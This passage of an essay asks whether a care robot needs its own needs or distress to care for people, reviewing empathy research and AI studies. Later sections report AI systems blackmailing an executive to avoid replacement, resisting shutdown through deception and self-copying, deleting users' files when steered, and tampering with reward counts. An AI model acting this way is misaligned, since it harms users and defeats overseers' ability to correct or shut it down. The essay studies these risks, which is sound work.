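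The first study took place at a polar plunge, where people jump into icy water for fun or charity. Participants read about Pat, who arrives determined to jump but backs out because of the cold. Some read the story before their own plunge and others within a week after it. Later studies used a tiring 20-minute memory test, unemployment and bullying. The table gives average compassion on a scale from 1 to 7, except for the memory test, where participants rated the other person's competence from 0 to 100.

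| Whom participants judged | Never went through it | Going through it now | Went through it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat, who backs out of the plunge (54 people) | 4.60 | – | 3.54 |
| An employee too tired to finish the memory test (135) | 47 | 54 | 42 |
| An unemployed man who starts selling drugs (227) | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| A bullied teenager who turns violent | 5.43 | – | 4.89 |
| A bullied teenager who keeps enduring it | 5.68 | – | 5.98 |

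People who had come through a hardship judged someone who hadn't coped with it more harshly than others did. The gap was about 0.65 standard deviations for Pat and between 0.41 and 0.46 for the other people who hadn't coped. But in the bullying study, which split 323 participants among three stories, former victims felt slightly more for the teenager who kept going than other participants did, and their history made no difference when the teenager's violence came from grief for a dead sibling.

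Ruttan and colleagues attribute the harshness to an ordeal looking easier once it is over. People remember that it was bad, but they can't bring back how bad it felt, and they know they got through it. People who used to be unemployed did rate unemployment as easier to overcome, and this statistically accounted for part of their lower compassion.

In the memory test, people in the middle of the experience knew as much about it as those who had finished a week earlier, but they rated the struggling employee 12 points higher. This answers the objection that the plunge may be easier than it looks and that people who had done it were just better informed.

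The people who had not yet plunged were about to, and nerves may have made them kind to Pat. Several results only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the result for sympathy towards the teenager who endured falls just short of it. The stories about drug dealing and attacks on innocent classmates also invite moral disapproval, which a hungry or bereaved person usually doesn't deserve. So the findings give little reason to expect harshness towards someone who is merely suffering, and more reason to expect it towards someone who seems to be suffering for too long, such as a widower who still can't cook for himself after two years.

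Few people expect this. In the last study, 99 of 112 participants thought a teacher who had overcome bullying would be more lenient with the violent teenager than a teacher with no experience of it.

Koo, Piff and Shariff (2022), in *If I Could Do It, So Can They*, found a similar pattern among wealthy Americans. Those who had become rich thought it was easier to improve one's position than those born rich did, and this belief predicted less empathy for the poor. The surveys covered 1,032 people, according to Ohio Ag Connection. The surveys can't show that rising from poverty caused the attitude, since people who already thought it was easy to improve one's position may have been more likely to become rich.

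Studies that measure hardship more broadly tend to find the opposite. The psychologists Daniel Lim and David DeSteno concluded that adversity on average probably fosters compassion (summarised in British Psychological Society, 2016). In *Investigating the role of adversity and benevolence beliefs* (Lim, 2024), 359 people reported the bad events in their lives, and those who reported more of them volunteered more and felt more concern for others. A second study followed 1,157 people over several years and found that recent misfortune predicted volunteering and charitable work only among those who already thought well of other people. Hardship may therefore strengthen existing concern more than create new concern.

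Continuing pain does not seem to have the same benefit. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, from 2025, compared people whose spinal cords were completely severed at chest level with healthy volunteers. The injured group scored lower on concern for others and on perspective-taking, and chronic pain was associated with a weaker inclination to respond helpfully. A severe injury changes a great deal besides pain, so pain may not be the cause. Still, the result does not fit easily with the idea that people who suffer more are more concerned about others' suffering.

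One half of Ruttan's explanation might not apply to a robot, because it can store its past readings and recall exactly how low its charge fell. But it could still reason that because it coped, others should too. That reasoning would be an even worse guide to a hungry person's prospects than a former dieter's memories, because the robot recovers completely within an hour of reaching a socket.

### Feeling similar and reading accurately

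Experience doesn't always make people kinder, and it may also make them worse at understanding what others feel. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) found this in four studies with 803 participants in all, reported in *Different faces of empathy*, although they had expected experience to help.

In the first, 207 Americans watched videos of young women talking about something upsetting, such as a partner's cheating or a fight with a parent. For each video, they rated how strongly the woman felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 6. The researchers added up the differences between these ratings and the woman's own. The average total was about 16, or 1.6 points per emotion. Participants also said how familiar they were with what each woman described.

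More familiarity went with less accuracy among those who tried to imagine how the woman felt (β = −0.45, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Each additional standard deviation of familiarity went with about two more points of error. Familiarity made no difference among those who imagined how they themselves would feel in her place. A second study with 201 people produced nearly the same figures, −0.49 and almost zero. Two further studies, with new videos and preregistered predictions, again found that people with similar experience were less accurate.

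Researchers can't randomly assign people's past experiences, so something else might explain the correlation. For example, a person who rates everything highly would claim more familiarity and would also overrate emotions the woman hardly felt. In addition, the women in the first study rated their emotions about a year after recording the videos, although those in the third did so immediately.

One part of the second study avoids both problems. The researchers had some participants rate the woman's feelings first and others begin with how they would feel themselves. The second group was less accurate, with an average error of 19.8 points instead of 18.5. The difference is small, but it came from simply reordering the questions. In the fourth study, people with similar experience felt more upset after the video, and this explained part of their inaccuracy. Daniel Batson's escape experiments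 suggest that being upset by someone's trouble can also make a person want to get away from it.

In the only earlier direct test, in 2010, Sara Hodges and colleagues found that women who had recently had a baby were no better than other women at working out what new mothers were thinking and feeling. Israelashvili and colleagues point out that the study was fairly small. Ruttan and colleagues cite the same experiment as one that linked experience to more sympathy. If both descriptions are right, the women who had recently had a baby cared more about the new mothers but did not understand them better.

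These results matter for the self-decoder because it reads others entirely from its own case. People are far more alike than a person and a robot, and even they seem to judge each other less accurately when they start from their own experience. Having more information does appear to help. Israelashvili and colleagues cite two studies in which people judged emotional expressions more accurately after learning more about what had caused the feeling, and another in which telling people to take the other person's perspective took more time but didn't improve accuracy.

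### How far a robot resembles the patients

Danziger's patients show that someone can recognise pain and be moved by it without having felt it. This doesn't show that a robot could do so as easily, because the patients had other ways to learn about pain. They have human bodies, so they know what a broken leg prevents a person from doing. They have watched people wince since infancy, and because they are at constant risk of serious injury, their families have good reason to tell them repeatedly what hurts. They also share a language in which people complain about their backs, and they learn from their culture when to take such complaints seriously.

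They also know other kinds of suffering. A woman who has never felt a burn may have been frightened, lonely or bereaved, and she can draw on how bad that felt when she sees someone else's burn. The neuroscientist Marco Loggia, commenting on the brain scans in Science News, asked how people empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man understands menstrual pain. He proposed that they may use the same brain regions as the patients. But the man has probably had a stomach cramp, and the dog's owner has probably shut a finger in a door, so each can draw on a similar pain of their own.

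Man and Damasio could therefore accept all this evidence and still say that a carer needs some distress of its own, even if it isn't the same distress. This is weaker than the claim that a machine needs its own version of hunger or pain, and it makes which variable the machine regulates much less important. A patient who draws on loneliness to appreciate a burn gets her motive from the loneliness, but she has to learn about burns some other way. If a robot worked in the same way, its low battery would only have to make people's distress matter to it. It would have to learn from people what a burn is like and what relieves it.

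The patients had the most trouble judging pain when nobody winced or cried out, which is when having felt something similar would have helped. A robot's own states would have to match human pain very closely to give it the same advantage. Someone who has fallen off a skateboard can estimate another skateboarder's pain because their backs are built alike. A robot that has had the same fall has data only on the damage to its casing, which is a poor basis for estimating a person's pain.

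No experiment on people can test the weaker claim, that caring about distress in others requires having felt some distress oneself, because everyone in these studies had felt some. The patients could not feel a burn, but they had felt other kinds of distress throughout their lives, and they scored as high as anyone else on emotional empathy.

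## Could care rest on something other than matching needs?

A machine might come to care about people without having anything like their hunger, pain or grief. It could depend on people for its own survival. It could learn what people need and have a separate motive to provide it. Or it could respond to signs of distress, as a parent gets up for a crying baby without being hungry or wet themselves.

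### Keeping options open

Christov-Moore and colleagues draw on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to base care on vulnerability and mortality, which machines and people could share even if their needs differ.

Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it. Putting the lid back on a jar takes little work, mending a smashed jar takes far more, and no amount of work lets a dead agent act again. An agent that wants to last therefore has reason to protect its empowerment, meaning its capacity to influence its future states.

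The usual measure of empowerment is the information an agent's actions carry about the states that follow. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Suppose a robot can bring about eight outcomes on its own, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. A colleague who opens doors and replaces worn parts raises the number to 16, or 4 bits. If she breaks her leg, the robot drops back to 3 bits, so it has a reason to help her recover. In a terminal state, every action has the same outcome, so empowerment is zero.

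Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent may gain in the short term by restricting others' options, but argue that this often backfires when agents depend on one another and cannot reverse their losses.

They also expect an agent that has learned about permanent loss to be wary of drastic actions. That caution would be useful in a robot that lifts patients, but it differs from care, which sometimes requires doing something irreversible for the patient's sake, as when a surgeon amputates a gangrenous foot.

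### An agent and its pet

As evidence, Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. The agents in it do not seek food or points for their own sake. At each step they score

α × (entropy of the action) + β × (entropy of the next state)

and they try to make the discounted total as large as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability. It is zero when only one thing can happen, and it grows with the number of equally likely possibilities. The constants α and β set how much each kind counts. Death leaves one action and one state for ever, so these agents avoid it although nobody rewards them for surviving. In a world with four rooms and limited energy, they wandered widely when they had plenty and headed straight for food when they were running out.

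In the pet experiment, a fence divides the arena, and the agent can open or close it with a lever in one corner. The fence confines the pet, which moves at random, but not the agent. When α and β were both 1, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time. When β was 0, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it had started. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call leaving the fence open a form of altruism because the agent gives up some variety in its own actions when it leaves the lever alone, and the pet gains room to move.

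Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that nobody gave the agent a goal of helping, but the programmers made the pet's location part of the agent's state, so the agent gets a reward, scaled by β, for the pet's unpredictability. Suppose the pet is equally likely to go to any of nine squares, including its own, when nothing is in its way. The entropy is then ln 9, or 2.20. Beside a closed fence it has only six squares, and the entropy is ln 6, or 1.79. With β at 1, an open fence is therefore worth 0.41 more to the agent at that moment than a closed one, and with β at 0 it is worth nothing extra. So β, whose value somebody chose, works much like a coupling weight.

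It also rewards unpredictable movement, regardless of the pet's welfare. A ball bouncing at random would get the same treatment as the pet, and a pet running in panic would be worth more to the agent than one asleep. In another of the paper's experiments, raising β made agents more attracted to a room where their movements had random results.

The result does not transfer easily to empowerment either. Empowerment counts only the variety in outcomes that depends on the agent's own actions, and the pet's random steps do not depend on those actions. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore gain little from letting the pet wander. Christov-Moore and colleagues say their proposal could use the pet experiment's principle instead, but then it would have the same problem with the bouncing ball.

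### A woman who will not recover

A woman with a clear mind and three weeks to live is a harder case for this kind of care than the bedridden man with dementia, who is difficult to coordinate with. She can talk to the robot and cooperate with it, but her empowerment will soon be zero whatever the robot does. Christov-Moore and colleagues call protecting others' capacity to act "instrumentally valuable" to an agent that depends on it, but the robot does not depend on hers. Nursing her adds nothing to its count of outcomes, and it could spend that time keeping a useful partner well.

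A defender could say that by now the robot treats her as part of itself. But Christov-Moore and colleagues tie that kind of extended self to coordination, reliability and a shared future, so the bond would weaken as she declined. A defender could also argue that people who saw the robot neglect the dying might stop maintaining it. But concern for its reputation gives the robot a reason to nurse her well only when somebody is likely to find out.

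The argument is stronger for people who are only temporarily dependent. A man with a broken hip may be back at work in six months, and a child will grow up, so a robot that plans far enough ahead has a reason to look after both.

Even a robot that valued the woman's options for her own sake could make bad choices. Morphine may leave her too drowsy to sit up or hold a conversation, and she may want it anyway.

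### Learning what people need

Another approach is to have the machine learn about hunger or grief from what people say, do and write, and to make their distress count directly in its choices. The formula for coupled drive then loses the agent's own part:

D = w × (estimated D(other))

The estimate can cover needs the machine lacks, because it does not come from the machine's own case. The bereaved woman's drive was 0.86, but a robot with no analogue of attachment registered only 0.05 of it. Suppose a learned model estimates her loss at 0.7 when it is really 0.9. The robot now registers 0.7² + 0.05, or 0.54. That is still too low, but it is six times the 0.09 of the neighbour who missed lunch, so the robot goes to the bereaved woman first.

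Large language models already contain much of this knowledge. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for it inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's internal activity during the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a pattern, or vector, for each emotion, which they could look for in the model's activity on other text.

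In one test, a user says he feels great and Tylenol has taken away all his pain, then asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became much stronger just before the model's reply. The user was equally cheerful both times, so the model was responding to the danger he was in, which a robot that read only faces would have missed.

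The model also uses largely separate patterns for the current speaker's emotions and the other party's. It can therefore represent a user's fear with little activity in the pattern it uses for fear in its own replies.

*The Pain Axis* reports a similar separation for pain in 25 openly available models. The researchers found a pattern that distinguishes sentences about pain from sentences about fear, anger and other unpleasant things, and measured it in 420 short conversations. On a scale where 0 is a model's average, the pain pattern scored +0.43 when users insulted, manipulated or threatened the model and −0.60 when users were suffering. It scored lowest, at −1.43, when users had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone. The fear pattern scored higher for suffering users (+0.38) than for harm to the model (+0.16). The researchers took each measurement just before the model replied, so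 the pain pattern may track the pain of whoever speaks next and not specifically the model's own. Either way, these models seem to register a user's trouble without representing it as they represent their own pain.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cautions that a model trained on human writing could inherit the relations between fear, anger and shame without having any emotions itself. This matters a great deal for whether the model feels anything, but less for this approach, which requires the model only to know about people's emotions.

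### From knowledge to behaviour

Researchers test whether such patterns affect a model's behaviour by adding them to its internal activity while it works, which they call steering. Sofroniew and colleagues steered an early version of Claude during a test in which it learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22 per cent of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" pattern raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering also changes the output of models with as few as 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

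Steering a model with emotion patterns sometimes has a small effect. In the trust tasks in *Social Priors* (2026), models decide how much money to transfer. Moderate steering changed the transfers by at most 13 cents, though stronger steering changed them more.

The "loving" vector is the one closest to care. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages whose emotional tone differed from the tone a reply should have, including a complaint that the model's last answer was useless. In every case the vector's activation rose as the model prepared to answer. But steering with the vector made the model sycophantic. In one example, a user wrote that his paintings predicted disasters and that he was now scared to paint them. Without steering, the model gently explained the role of coincidence and selective memory. It encouraged him to see his paintings as a gift when the vector was strengthened,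 and rejected the idea more bluntly than usual when it was weakened. The added warmth made the model worse at meeting this man's need for help doubting his belief.

Kindness in conversation also has several parts. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored three of them separately from 0 to 2: acknowledging a person's feelings, showing an understanding of the situation, and asking the person to say more. Steering one model, Llama 3.1, towards asking questions raised that score by 0.57 but lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by about 0.23. A developer could not make a model more caring simply by steering it towards one of these behaviours. The scores describe the wording of replies, so they cannot show whether anybody was better off.

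### What a sociopath knows

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, including Damasio, argue in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) that such models "parse 'hunger' without ever knowing need". They propose giving the models internal states that the models would monitor and regulate.

There is some evidence that language models lack information about bodies. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared how strongly people and models connect words with sensations inside the body. Their ratings were largely similar for "disgust" and "distress", but the models' ratings were lower for "leukemia" and "rabies", apparently because they reflected the disease's definition rather than what it is like to be ill. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) found that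 models also differ from people in how they relate bodily sensations to beauty and arousal, and suggests that such sensations are hard to learn from language alone. A battery would not obviously correct this weakness, since running low on charge would not teach a model about leukemia, whereas learning from more patients might.

The objection also draws a comparison with sociopaths, who know what people feel and hurt them anyway. Crable's example is an AI that schedules surgery and begins to put patients with generous insurance ahead of sicker ones.

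That scheduler would be doing wrong because it gave weight to money. If its only aim were to reduce the harm patients suffer by waiting, it would have no reason to favour the well insured, whether or not it shared anyone's pain. A sociopath has wants of his own and can pursue them. *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, a philosophical paper, likens his intact practical reasoning to that of the self-interested agent in economics. A machine could have the sociopath's knowledge without his wants. The agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma study had no needs, yet they kept cooperating once each gave enough weight to the other's payoff.

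Designers would still have to decide what the weight applies to. If the machine estimates distress from what people say about their mood, it can lower the estimate by flattering them, and it would detect no distress in the man who felt great on 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. If it instead estimates people's real condition, it may act on a confident but wrong estimate of what they need, such as by bringing lunch to a man who is fasting. This is the main weakness of the approach, and giving the machine its own needs would not remove it.

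### Answering a cry

Parents look after babies whose needs are unlike their own. In "The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care" (2013), the American psychologist Stephanie Preston traces human altruism to this kind of care. Her model is a mother rat that retrieves pups from outside the nest. A young pup cannot keep itself warm, and it calls when it gets cold. The mother carries it back even though she is warm herself. She does not have to work out what is wrong, because being in the nest solves most problems a stray pup is likely to have.

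In Preston's account, a pup can prompt either avoidance or approach. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups at first, then begin to look after them after several days together. In new mothers, hormones shift the balance towards approach straight away by acting on a part of the hypothalamus that works with the brain's reward system. In a 1960s experiment, mother rats that could press a bar to receive a pup kept pressing, and carried hundreds of pups to the nest in a few hours. Mothers will also retrieve pups that are not theirs.

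Preston thinks people have inherited a version of this response. It is strongest when someone is helpless, visibly distressed and in immediate need, and when the observer knows what to do, as when a toddler falls into a pond.

A machine built this way would need a detector for signs of distress, an urge to help that lasts until the signs stop, and a set of responses suited to the usual causes. It would not need to resemble the person or benefit from helping them. The robot would come when the dying woman called out at night, just as the rat goes to a pup that can do nothing in return.

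The weakness is relying on signals. Reed warblers go on feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own young out of the nest. In 1998 the zoologist Nick Davies and two colleagues showed that a single cuckoo chick calls like a whole brood of warblers. The agents that rushed to help whenever a partner turned red made a similar mistake. People in need may also give no signal. A widower may stop cooking without telling anyone, and a man with heatstroke may be too confused to ask for help. A robot whose urge to help ends when the crying ends might also learn to sedate people.

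Grief fits this account particularly badly because it has no equivalent of the nest, a single remedy that usually works. Preston's conditions imply a weak response to needs that are slow, quiet and hard to relieve, which describes much grief after the funeral and much long-term hunger. Human parents make up for this by learning which cry means hunger and when to check on a baby who has been quiet for too long. A robot would need a learned model of people to do the same.

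### What would a machine's own needs add?

The argument from a shared predicament depends on needs, because an agent with nothing to lose has no reason to protect the partners who keep it going. Making a robot more fragile would give it more reason to look after its mechanic, but no more reason to sit with a dying woman. The argument's best-known demonstration, however, does not depend on needs. In the account of the pet experiment, neither the agent nor the pet has any hunger or injury to worry about.

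A machine with a learned model of people would gain much less from having needs of its own. It would learn little about human pain from them unless its body were very like a human one, and they would compete with the needs of the person in its care. Suppose a robot is 0.6 below its set point for charge, and fetching a man's medicine would take it to 0.7 below, raising its own drive by 0.13. The medicine would bring the man from 0.5 to 0.3 below his set point, cutting his drive by 0.16, which is worth 0.08 to the robot at a coupling weight of 0.5. The robot therefore stays put, whereas it would go if only the man's drive counted.

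The second robot would still have a reason to recharge, because a robot with a flat battery cannot bring tomorrow's medicine. It would look after itself for the man's sake, and it would let its battery run flat if that were the only way to reach him in time.

*The Pain Axis* also gives a reason to doubt that distress makes a machine more considerate. The researchers added the pain pattern to a mid-sized model, Qwen 2.5 32B, and had it choose between two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other did nothing. The model chose to delete them 75 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers added a random pattern of the same strength and never when they added nothing. It did so even without a promise of relief, and it chose to delete its own weights just as often, so it was not protecting itself. The state was artificial, and the researchers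 had first trained the model to stop denying that it has feelings. When users merely insulted or manipulated the model, it never pressed the harmful button in 560 choices. The results show no sign of extra concern for the user, but they do not show how a machine would behave with bodily distress of its own.

A machine that answers cries must above all be bothered when one goes unanswered. The philosopher Patricia Churchland argued in *Braintrust* (2011) that evolution achieved this in mammals by extending the circuits for looking after oneself to one's young, so that a threat to a pup affects its mother somewhat like a threat to herself. If she is right, parental care grew out of the carer's own needs. An engineer could get there more directly by making the number of unanswered cries a regulated variable with a set point of zero. This variable would really be an ordinary penalty, like the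 "health" variable in Crable's article, but that matters less here because the variable does not have to resemble anything a person needs.

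## What are the risks of giving a machine distress of its own?

A machine that has to keep itself going may put its own survival ahead of people's needs. If people's distress adds to its own, it has a reason to help them, but also a reason to get away from them. And if its distress resembles human pain closely enough, the machine itself might suffer.

### Resisting the off switch

According to the American computer scientist Omohundro (2008), even a chess-playing robot will resist shutdown unless its makers take special precautions. The robot picks whatever action leads to the most wins, and it can't win while unplugged, so it has a reason to resist even without a fear of death. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that if the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

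*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a gap in this argument. Staying switched on helps an agent win at chess, but an agent may have several goals, and what helps one can hinder another. A robot that also wanted to obey its owner might let him switch it off. Without knowing an agent's goals and how much each matters to it, nobody can conclude that it will protect itself.

The gap is much narrower for machines with needs, because their makers deliberately make survival one of their goals. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, which cites Omohundro's paper, calls for an agent with "its own meta-goal of self-preservation". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes an agent that survives in order to do something else from one that treats survival as an end in itself. The chess robot might accept shutdown if a stronger robot were going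 to finish the tournament, but that would give a robot that valued survival for its own sake no reason to accept.

Rewarding a machine for reducing its drive doesn't always give it a reason to resist shutdown. A robot that discounts the future gets a slightly negative total reward from running down and recharging, so at its set point it would prefer shutdown, which brings zero. If it is already 0.4 below the set point and about to recharge, shutdown would deprive it of a reward of 0.16, so it has a reason to resist. To give the robot a general reason to avoid shutdown, a designer has to count being off itself as a large deviation. Mortal agents of the kind Christov-Moore and colleagues describe would avoid shutdown more consistently, because an agent that is off has no empowerment, or influence over future states. The researchers define a terminal state from the agent's own point of view,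 so the agent might treat being switched off as death even if an engineer planned to turn it back on.

AI agents can resist shutdown without having needs of their own, and giving them needs would add a reason to do so. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that, in controlled tests, agents have tried to avoid shutdown through deception, pressure and, in a few cases, attempts to copy themselves to another machine. The paper identifies no confirmed incident outside research settings and no sign that these agents want to survive.

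### Would empathy restrain it?

Man and Damasio acknowledge that stories about robots "often end poorly for their human creators". Asked whether their own robots would be dangerous, they answer in Science News, "We suggest not", provided that the robot can also know about the feelings of others. Knowing is not enough, because Yoshida and Man's cognitive agents knew how hungry their partners were and let them starve. Safety has to come from Man and Damasio's other requirement, the obligatory link between the robot's feelings and other people's.

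Even with that link, the robot can put itself first. Suppose a power cut leaves a care home with one working socket. The robot is 0.7 below its set point for charge, and plugging itself in would bring it to 0.2 below, which cuts its drive by 0.45. Plugging in a resident's oxygen machine would bring him from 0.6 to 0.1 below his own set point, which cuts his drive by 0.35. At a coupling weight of 0.5, his relief counts as 0.175 for the robot, so the robot takes the socket. A coupled drive doesn't rank people's needs above the robot's, so either can outweigh the other. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics avoid this by ranking self-protection below protecting and obeying people, however great the robot's need.

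Empathy is also a poor safeguard against a robot resisting shutdown. An engineer who wants to shut a robot down for an update is probably not in distress. If the robot blocks her, her annoyance will add a little to the robot's drive, but shutdown may threaten everything it has been built to protect.

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They counter that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world, but with no stake in it, may be more dangerous. They add that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because such agents share their makers' priorities.

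The comparison leaves out a machine that has no stake of its own but gives weight to human welfare. Having a stake in the world also doesn't give a machine a stake in people. A robot needs electricity and spare parts, and would do well in cold, dry air with no crops growing anywhere. As for correction, a robot that depends on engineers for repairs has good reason to let them repair it, but no such reason to let them scrap it. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect mortal agents to be cautious about irreversible actions, and such an agent would be most cautious about its own shutdown.

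### Leaving the room

When someone else's suffering upsets a person, helping is only one way to feel better. Psychologists call this upset personal distress and distinguish it from empathic concern, which is feeling for the other person. In 1981 the American psychologist Daniel Batson and four colleagues published two experiments designed to distinguish these two motives for helping by giving people an easy way to leave the situation.

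Each participant, a female psychology student, watched a recording of another young woman, Elaine, pretending to receive electric shocks at random intervals while she worked. The participant believed that the broadcast was live and the shocks were real. Elaine was due to complete up to ten trials. Some participants had agreed to watch only two, so they could soon leave (easy escape), while others expected to watch them all (difficult escape). After the second trial, Elaine seemed to be suffering. She explained that she had been thrown against an electric fence as a child, and the researchers asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

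In the first experiment, the researchers varied concern by showing each of 44 women a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either like her own or unlike them. In the second, 48 women took a harmless capsule. Half heard that it would make them feel uneasy, so they attributed their unease to the capsule and interpreted what they felt for Elaine as concern. The other half heard that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so they interpreted their reaction to Elaine as distress. The table shows how many volunteered to take the shocks.

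| Participants | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like them | 91% | 82% |
| Mainly distressed | 33% | 75% |
| Mainly concerned | 83% | 58% |

Women with little concern for Elaine mostly helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and mostly left when they could. Those with more concern usually helped either way. Each percentage comes from only 11 or 12 women, so the exact figures mean little, but In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments using the same logic consistently found that people with little concern help less when escape is easy. Psychologists still dispute whether the concerned women acted selflessly. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people help those they feel at one with, and so are partly helping themselves. For a care robot, whether it stays when it could leave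 matters more than whether its motives are selfless.

Yoshida and Man's first coupled agents could not escape their partners' states. The simulator fed the partner's real state into the agent's drive at every step, wherever the agent was, so the agent could lower that part of its drive only by changing the partner's state. In Batson's terms, escape was difficult in every run. We would therefore expect the helping that Yoshida and Man recorded whether the motive was personal distress or concern.

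A real robot can turn its camera to the wall instead of helping someone in distress. Suppose it is 0.1 below its own set point, a man is 0.8 below his, and the coupling weight is 0.5. Helping him would bring him to 0.4 below but drain the robot to 0.3 below. The robot's total drive would fall from 0.33 to 0.17, for a reward of 0.16. If its software treats a missing signal as no distress, turning away cuts its drive to 0.01, for a reward of 0.32. Doubling the coupling weight to 1 raises the reward for helping to 0.40 and the reward for turning away to 0.64. Making this robot care more, in the sense of increasing the weight, therefore increases the advantage of turning away.

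Giving the robot memory solves this problem. If it keeps its last estimate of the man's distress until it has evidence that he is better, it gains nothing by turning away. The concerned women in Batson's experiments may have been in a similar position, because they would still have known about Elaine after leaving the laboratory.

Memory doesn't stop a robot from tampering with the estimate itself. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess robot whose goal is to make its recorded count of wins as large as possible. It can add to the count without playing. He thinks the problem disappears if the goal refers to actual games. Similarly, a robot should aim to improve the man's condition, not the number that represents it. That is hard to arrange when the robot can learn about his condition only through its sensors. Locking the number away may not be enough either, since Omohundro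 expects a sufficiently intelligent system to treat barriers as problems to solve.

The worst way for a machine to relieve its own distress is to remove the source. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* warns that robots capable of pain could become "motivated to eliminate the sources of their pain", including the people who came to them for empathy. This risk is especially high for a care robot whose distress rises with its patient's, because a patient in agony is then a source of pain to the robot. Designers can reduce the danger by counting a patient's death as the worst possible outcome rather than as zero drive. They would need to do something similar for sedation, abandonment and every other way of silencing a patient.

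Experiments on language models suggest that distress might also lead a machine to do harm when it isn't trying to escape the distress. In another button test in *The Pain Axis*, the model with the added pain pattern had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, and it chose the harmful one 94 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on factual questions was unchanged, so it was not simply confused. *The Pain Axis* concludes that the pattern disrupts harm avoidance more than it produces relief-seeking. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, says the evidence for relief-seeking had significant confounds. A robot designed around distress would need testing for both relief-seeking and disrupted harm avoidance.

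### When distress might be suffering

The discussion so far applies whether or not the machine feels anything. If it does feel distress, its makers have caused suffering in order to prevent suffering. Lim and Yalçin call this morally fraught and ask whether the benefit could justify the harm.

In *Artificial Suffering*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could one day outnumber people, and it might be impossible to undo their creation. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no accepted theory of consciousness, or of suffering in anything other than an animal. He considers it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it.

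He proposes four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a bad state as its own.
- Some of its states are bad for it, in the sense that it wants them to end.
- It cannot recognise its model of itself as a model, so the pain seems plainly real and it has no way to stand back from it.

Metzinger claims that blocking any one of the four conditions prevents suffering, not that meeting all four guarantees it. A robot vacuum cleaner gives no sign of meeting the first two. The soft robots that Man and Damasio imagine would come closer, because they would have a detailed model of a fragile body and would work to end some of their own states. Metzinger would give moral consideration to any system with even a rudimentary conscious self-model, which would include such a robot if it were conscious at all.

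Metzinger's argument gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, so someone who weighs the two equally might accept more risk. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that his case rests on a category error and is unsound as it stands. Metzinger also sees a problem with his own programme, because the research needed to understand artificial suffering could be what first produces it.

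Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, look for a way to keep consciousness and avoid the suffering. The obvious solution is to build machines that are not conscious, but they doubt that companies would stick to it if consciousness made machines work better. They also reject removing the self-model or the machine's preferences, because it would need both to function. Letting it see through its self-model would cost too much processing. They suggest three alternatives:

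- Train the machine to identify with bare awareness instead of with its self-model, as some experienced meditators aim to do. Bad states would still occur and guide behaviour, but they would not belong to anyone.
- Extend its sense of self to cover the part of the program that hands out rewards, as well as the part that chooses actions. It would then experience a bad state together with its cause, and could watch its progress towards ending it.
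- Switch the self-model off during routine work, and on again for learning or hard decisions.

Agarwal and Edelman leave open whether any of these would work. The second and third seem badly suited to care. Agarwal and Edelman admit that extending the self would not relieve suffering that comes from pursuing unattainable goals, and a robot that shares the distress of a dying woman or a new widower has such a goal. Switching the self-model on only when needed would spare the robot distress while it does the laundry, but not in emergencies, when its distress would be highest. Identifying with bare awareness is more promising, if it is possible. They predict that it would also make machines kinder, since bare awareness is the same in everyone.

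### The cost of a closer match

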